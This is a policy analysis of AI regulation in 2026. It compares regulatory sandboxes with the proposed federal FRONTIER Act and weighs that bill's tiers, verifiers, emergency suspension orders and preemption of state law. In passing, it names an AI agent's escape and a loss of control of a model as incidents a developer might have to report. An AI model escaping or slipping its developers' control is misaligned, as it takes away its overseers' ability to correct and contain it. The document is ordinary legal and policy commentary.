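Supporters say that regulators often can't tell which old rules still do any good until somebody tries working without them. Few legislators would rely on a company's word to repeal a requirement that doctors approve routine refills. After a year of supervised renewals, they would at least have some data, and patients who struggle to see a doctor would have received their drugs sooner. The office says that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Cruz says that a sandbox is "not a free pass," because participants must still obey every law that hasn't been waived.

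Critics think this amounts to deregulation by exception. Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, said in 2018 that "toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules." A company with a waiver can do what its rivals can't, and the public may hear about the waiver only after it is granted, as Utah's medical board did. If a rule is unnecessary, the legislature could repeal it for everyone after an open debate.

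The supporters' argument is strongest for short tests with published results, where an independent body measures the harm and lawmakers must decide what to do with the rule at the end. The British sandbox meets the first condition but usually leaves the rule unchanged. Utah comes closer, because its AI office must send the legislature an annual report on the agreements it has signed, the results and any laws it recommends. A ten-year waiver under the SANDBOX Act would be hard to defend as an experiment, particularly if the White House had overruled an agency's refusal to grant it.

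### A poor fit for frontier laws

Sandboxes have mostly helped small firms that want to sell a product and aren't sure what the law allows. The large developers that owe SB 53's heavier duties can afford lawyers, which would count against them if they applied under the FCA's criteria. There would also be too few of them to learn much from. Even with 56 firms, Cornelli and colleagues had trouble separating the sandbox's effect from the quality of its participants. And if a law covers only five developers, a waiver for one exempts a fifth of the companies the law was written for.

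Limiting the size of a frontier AI test wouldn't limit the danger either. If Doctronic serves 1,000 patients, at most 1,000 can receive a bad renewal, but if a developer releases a frontier model to 1,000 people, one of them could use it to build a weapon that harms people far outside the test. Frontier laws also apply before a model has any customers, when the risks include theft of its weights and misuse inside the company. The EU's AI Office may now run a sandbox for applications that a provider builds on its own model, but the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk still apply to the underlying model.

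The SANDBOX Act would not have much effect on today's frontier laws either, because it covers federal regulations and guidance, while California, New York and Illinois wrote their main duties into state statutes. According to Steptoe, the bill also leaves out duties that a federal statute expressly imposes. It would matter more if Congress passed a frontier law and left the details to an agency. The White House could then excuse a developer from those details for a decade, creating under-coverage without changing the law's text.

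Some parts of a sandbox could still be useful. A state could let a developer replace one way of reporting with another and compare what officials learn from each. For example, the developer could give officials continuous access to test results instead of quarterly summaries. That would address the Reason Foundation's worry that the summaries will become a formality, without reducing what the state knows.

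Utah's 2026 law also introduced "joint interpretation agreements," in which the AI office, an agency and a company agree on how a law applies to a product without waiving any of its requirements. A developer unsure whether it had to report an agent's escape could use one to settle the question in advance. Regulators would need to publish these agreements, because a private interpretation for one of five covered companies could change much of what the law does.

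## The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that combines several safeguards

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a frontier AI bill that uses some version of every safeguard in this report except a sandbox. H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules and receive reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a dangerous model. Combining so many safeguards in one law can weaken some of them, and the bill's text has several examples.

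The bill takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from California's SB 53 but fills some of that law's gaps. A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone got hurt, and any loss of control of a model. The definition also covers help with a "cyber weapon," so it could apply to some attacks that a person directs with a model's help.

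### Three tiers and a $12 billion gap

Any company that trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer. It would have to publish a report on each new model by the time of release. It would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened.

A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the framework. Every three months, it would normally also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses in-house.

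The top tier, "very large frontier developers," consists of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. These companies would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization." The verifier would judge whether a company's promises were good enough, whereas an ordinary auditor checks whether the company keeps them.

Three hypothetical developers each have one model above the compute threshold. Acorn sells a popular chatbot. Beacon is a research laboratory with rich investors and almost nothing to sell. Corner is a supermarket chain that trained its own general-purpose model. The figures cover three years.

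| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Tier under the bill | Tier if either test were enough | Tier on spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acorn | $20 billion | $25 billion | Very large | Very large | Very large |
| Beacon | $30 million | $12 billion | Lowest | Very large | Very large |
| Corner | $150 billion | $400 million | Lowest | Very large | Lowest |

Beacon spends enough for the top tier but earns too little even for the middle one. It would need no safety framework, auditor or verifier. It would not have to publish a report on a model it never released, so the government might hear nothing from it until something went wrong. If Beacon's revenue rose to $60 million, it would enter the middle tier and stay there until its revenue exceeded $5 billion.

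King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a laboratory could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue. He wants Congress to put a developer in the top tier if it meets either the revenue test or the spending test. That would include Beacon, but it would also give Corner the same duties as Acorn because of its grocery sales. Using spending alone would put all three companies in sensible tiers, though it would miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply.

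The bill also has a smaller gap. Developers must add their affiliates' revenue and spending to their own, but the bill defines affiliates only in terms of control "through an intermediary." Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it could let a rich parent company keep its AI subsidiary in a lower tier.

### Thresholds that can only rise

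The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation was published.

The bill also directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. But better algorithms are often a reason to lower a compute threshold. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would be unable to cover them, despite the bill's instruction to do so.

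King also makes this criticism. He doubts that progress will always come from bigger training runs, and thinks the Under Secretary should at least be able to raise or lower the compute threshold. He would prefer to give models a second way to qualify, by scoring high on tests the Commerce Department chooses. The EU's AI Act already lets officials designate a capable model that falls below its compute threshold.

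The sponsors don't appear to have published a detailed defense of the one-way rule, but there is a reasonable case for it. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed threshold automatically, so the regulator mainly needs a way to let companies out. A startup that stays below 10^26 operations could be sure that no official would extend the law to it. Elected legislators would have to vote publicly to cover weaker or poorer developers. A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 had a similar rule for developers behind the frontier.

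This is strong protection against coverage growth, but it relies on Congress to fix under-coverage, and Congress is slow. The ban on lowering thresholds might not matter much in ordinary years, judging by the export limits on computers, which presidents could have moved either way but only raised. The ban would matter most after new evidence of danger, when officials might want to lower the threshold.

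It could also make mistakes hard to undo. The Under Secretary might raise the compute threshold to 10^27, only for dangerous models to appear below it. The bill does not make clear whether repealing the increase would then count as a forbidden decrease. Congress could solve both problems by allowing temporary decreases that expire after a year unless Congress confirms them.

### Duties can still grow

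The sponsors describe the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow" in the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the bill does limit it to a list of subjects. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license and oversee verifiers, define which changes to a model or framework require a new disclosure, and set procedures for reports. Every rule would require public notice and comment.

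However, several items on the list are open-ended. The regulations must cover, "at a minimum," everything the bill requires of a safety framework, so they could require more. The Under Secretary would review them every year, could require extra information in incident reports, and could write any other rules reasonably necessary to run the verification system. The regulator could therefore require more of the companies already covered, but could not bring in more companies. New York's AI office has a similar power to add reporting and publication duties.

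Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that state laws lack this kind of rulemaking. He was writing about the sponsors' June draft, but the argument also applies to the later bill. He says xAI satisfied SB 53 with a bare framework that described its safety practices only in general terms, and that California had no realistic way to demand more. He also expects auditors in Illinois to compete for business by going easy on the companies that pay them, because the state's law gives nobody explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors.

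King is more optimistic about competition. He thinks developers will avoid verifiers known for slow or incompetent work, and that verifiers will be rigorous because they could lose their licenses. The second argument is better, because a developer that wants a fast, competent verifier may also want a lenient one, and only the regulator has a clear reason to object to leniency.

Too little regulation is also a risk. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on a client, so it would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed none. The bill provides no general funding for the new office, only fees to cover the cost of registering large developers. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce Department body that would have run the system.

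### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Verifiers would judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines these as safeguards strong enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This reverses the usual cost-benefit test by making the developer justify the model. Under the old chemicals law, for example, EPA had to justify a restriction.

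Because the standard compares a model's total expected benefits with its total expected harm, a very useful model could pass while remaining very dangerous. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 4% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $40 billion a year, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. A safeguard costing $100 million a year that cut the chance to 1% would prevent $30 billion in expected losses each year, but the developer could refuse to add it and still meet the standard.

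The bill doesn't stop a verifier from giving extreme losses more weight than this arithmetic does. It also doesn't specify how to count benefits or whether they include the developer's profits. Two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer chooses which one to hire. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule avoids part of this problem because plants must provide a basic level of protection regardless of cost. A better standard for AI would set a similar minimum, then require any further safeguard whose benefits exceed its cost.

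A failing assessment would also have limited consequences. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would have another week to give its opinion of the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary. If the verifier thought the risk was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier, withholding access or failing to file its response, but it sets no fine for ignoring the verifier's advice. Bullock had complained about the same omission in the June draft. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

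### Emergency orders that expire

The Secretary could then order any frontier developer, including one in the lowest tier, to suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violating it could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

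The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary decision that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. If the Secretary issues the order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. If the developer asks on the last day, the Secretary has until April 10 to decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on April 15, so the Secretary may have only five days to replace it with a final order.

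A final order requires a written finding that includes the supporting facts. It lasts 90 days, in this case until mid-July. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. The Secretary must lift the order earlier if the danger passes, and must send Congress a copy of every order and renewal within three days.

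The FRONTIER Act uses expiry dates well. When Congress set surveillance powers to expire, it could renew a whole program without learning how officials were using it. Here, to renew an order, the Secretary would have to explain why one model was still dangerous, and a court could review the explanation. But the Secretary alone would decide on each renewal, which is much easier than passing a bill, so a determined official could keep a model offline for years. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, developers could go to court only to argue that the power itself was unconstitutional.

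The bill's definition of "imminent" is a bigger weakness. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but doesn't require the disaster to be near. A Secretary could argue that any model with a material chance of someday helping to build a weapon already meets the test. Courts might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent," but they would have to depart from Congress's own definition. Legislators could avoid the dispute by requiring evidence that the harm is likely to happen soon unless the government acts.

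Another safeguard would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground, and no existing law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to this part of the bill.

The sponsors had a recent example in the June export control order on Anthropic's models, which Bullock says effectively forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. He thinks the Commerce Department may have had a good reason, but that the powers it used were legally doubtful and gave the company no due process. The exclusivity clause would stop officials from stretching an export law this way in a similar emergency.

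The clause applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the ground for a restriction, so officials could get around it by citing trade policy or a smaller danger and using another law. The clause could also prevent a necessary response, because if a Commerce Secretary refused to act, no other department could step in on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock described Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, as generally skeptical of AI safety concerns.

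### Who gained when the sunset disappeared

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the same sponsors released on June 4. The draft also covered jobs, education and cybersecurity. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it closely followed the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, but applied even its basic duties only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Beacon would therefore have had no duties under the draft.

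| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties begin at | $500 million in revenue | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending |
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | All large developers | Very large developers only |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can change coverage | Commerce Department, by updating key definitions | Under Secretary, by raising thresholds |
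| Emergency orders | None | 45 days, then 90 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws it would preempt | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those on three functions |
| Expiry of preemption | Three years | None |
| Expiry of transparency and audit duties | Three years | None |

The June draft's preemption drew the most criticism. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group ARI, as saying it would turn today's state laws into "a federal ceiling." King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. Bullock thought the federal duties were the best yet proposed, but that the preemption made the draft harmful overall. He expected courts to apply the preemption to any state law that companies could obey only by changing how they developed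 a model, which might include rules to protect children from chatbots.

Trahan's office defended the three-year limit on preemption in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged." DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the federal transparency and audit duties would also have ended after three years. Unless Congress acted, developers would have lost their protection from state laws and been freed from most of the federal duties at the same time.

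That would have given states and safety groups a strong position in 2029 or 2030. If talks had failed, the state laws would have taken effect again, and states could have passed new ones. Developers would have had a good reason to accept stricter federal duties in exchange for renewed preemption. The deadline could have led to added duties, much as the FDA's fee renewals did, but it would also have given Congress a chance to narrow duties that had proved useless.

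Developers gained most when the sponsors dropped the sunset. They would no longer face a return to separate state rules on these subjects, or have to bargain every three years to prevent it. People who wanted lasting federal oversight also gained, because the duties would not lapse if Congress did nothing. States lost their guaranteed chance to revisit the arrangement, but they benefited from the sponsors' decision to narrow the preemption.

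The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas connected with frontier safety: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The June draft would have displaced a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. That law would probably survive under the FRONTIER Act because its disclosures are not about catastrophic risk.

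Many critics preferred replacing state rules on frontier safety with federal rules on the same subjects, which Bullock had said would be a very reasonable compromise. According to King, Bullock later called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

### What the preemption leaves open

The narrower preemption clause would probably stop a state from requiring a developer to publish a safety plan. It would not clearly stop the state from requiring a shutdown mechanism or banning the release of dangerous models, because neither is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Developers would argue that such laws conflicted with the federal system, and courts might agree. But a governor who wanted to do more about frontier AI, such as New York's Kathy Hochul with her proposed "kill switch," would have a reason to choose stricter measures because the milder ones were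 unavailable.

It is also unclear what "new" means. King writes that the bill would override new state laws, which suggests that older ones might stand. But the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, and all three were already enacted or awaiting signature before the bill appeared. Judges would start with the bill's text, which does not define the word.

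If the clause does displace existing laws, it could leave a gap of up to a year between state and federal rules. The bill sets no later date for preemption, so it would apparently begin as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would have a year to publish federal safety frameworks and hire auditors, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. In the meantime, a developer could stop following SB 53's rules on frameworks. Legislators could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal counterpart began.

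The protection from state law also extends to developers that have no federal duties. The bar on state incident-reporting rules covers safety incidents involving "an AI model," with no compute threshold. A developer below the federal threshold of 10^26 operations would not have to report an incident to the federal government, and its state probably couldn't require it to report one either. The Under Secretary's power to raise the threshold is meant to keep the federal law narrow, but each increase would probably leave more companies with no duty to report incidents to either government.

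The bill also doesn't make preemption depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, for instance as a violation of free speech, the ban on state disclosure rules might survive. A sunset would have limited any resulting gap in regulation to three years. Without one, Congress would have to pass another law to let the states act again.

### Two broader federal bills

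Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Energy Department and bar developers of the most advanced models from releasing them without taking part. The bill appears to include a sunset clause that would end the program after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

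Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make the whole testing program temporary, while Obernolte and Trahan's would make the institution permanent and each use of its strongest power temporary. The second approach is safer against an accidental lapse. If Congress forgot to renew the testing program, compulsory testing would stop for every developer, whereas a Secretary's failure to renew an emergency order would affect only one model.

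The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is far broader. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the ban would criminalize AI that people already use. A company can check its spending or the size of its training run against a numerical threshold, but it may struggle to tell whether a model has a forbidden trait. If ordinary models already have such a trait, the law would cover them from the start, without any scope creep.

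The strongest argument for a broader law is that one covering only a few rich developers may be too narrow to prevent a disaster. The Ban Act's supporters could point to Beacon, which has the money to attempt a superintelligent system but would have almost no obligations under the FRONTIER Act. But that gap is a reason to fix the tiers, which Congress could do without banning any existing model.

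### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. The latest action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and neither committee appears to have voted on it. As with the SANDBOX Act, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it by January.

They would then face a different Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November. That could help Trahan, but the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release. Bullock observed in July that neither sponsor seemed to have the support of party leaders. A new version could include stricter duties and even less preemption.

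The bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump has demanded "one Federal Standard" to replace state rules, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). In the spring, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The administration has since become more willing to oversee frontier models, but it may resist an Under Secretary whose main job is to write rules for them.

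Democrats are therefore likely to offer preemption in return for federal duties, and the bargain could restore the preemption's expiry date. If it does, legislators will have to decide whether the federal duties should expire on the same day. If the duties were permanent but the preemption lapsed, that would favor the states, because developers would have to ask Congress to renew their protection from state laws while still obeying the federal law.
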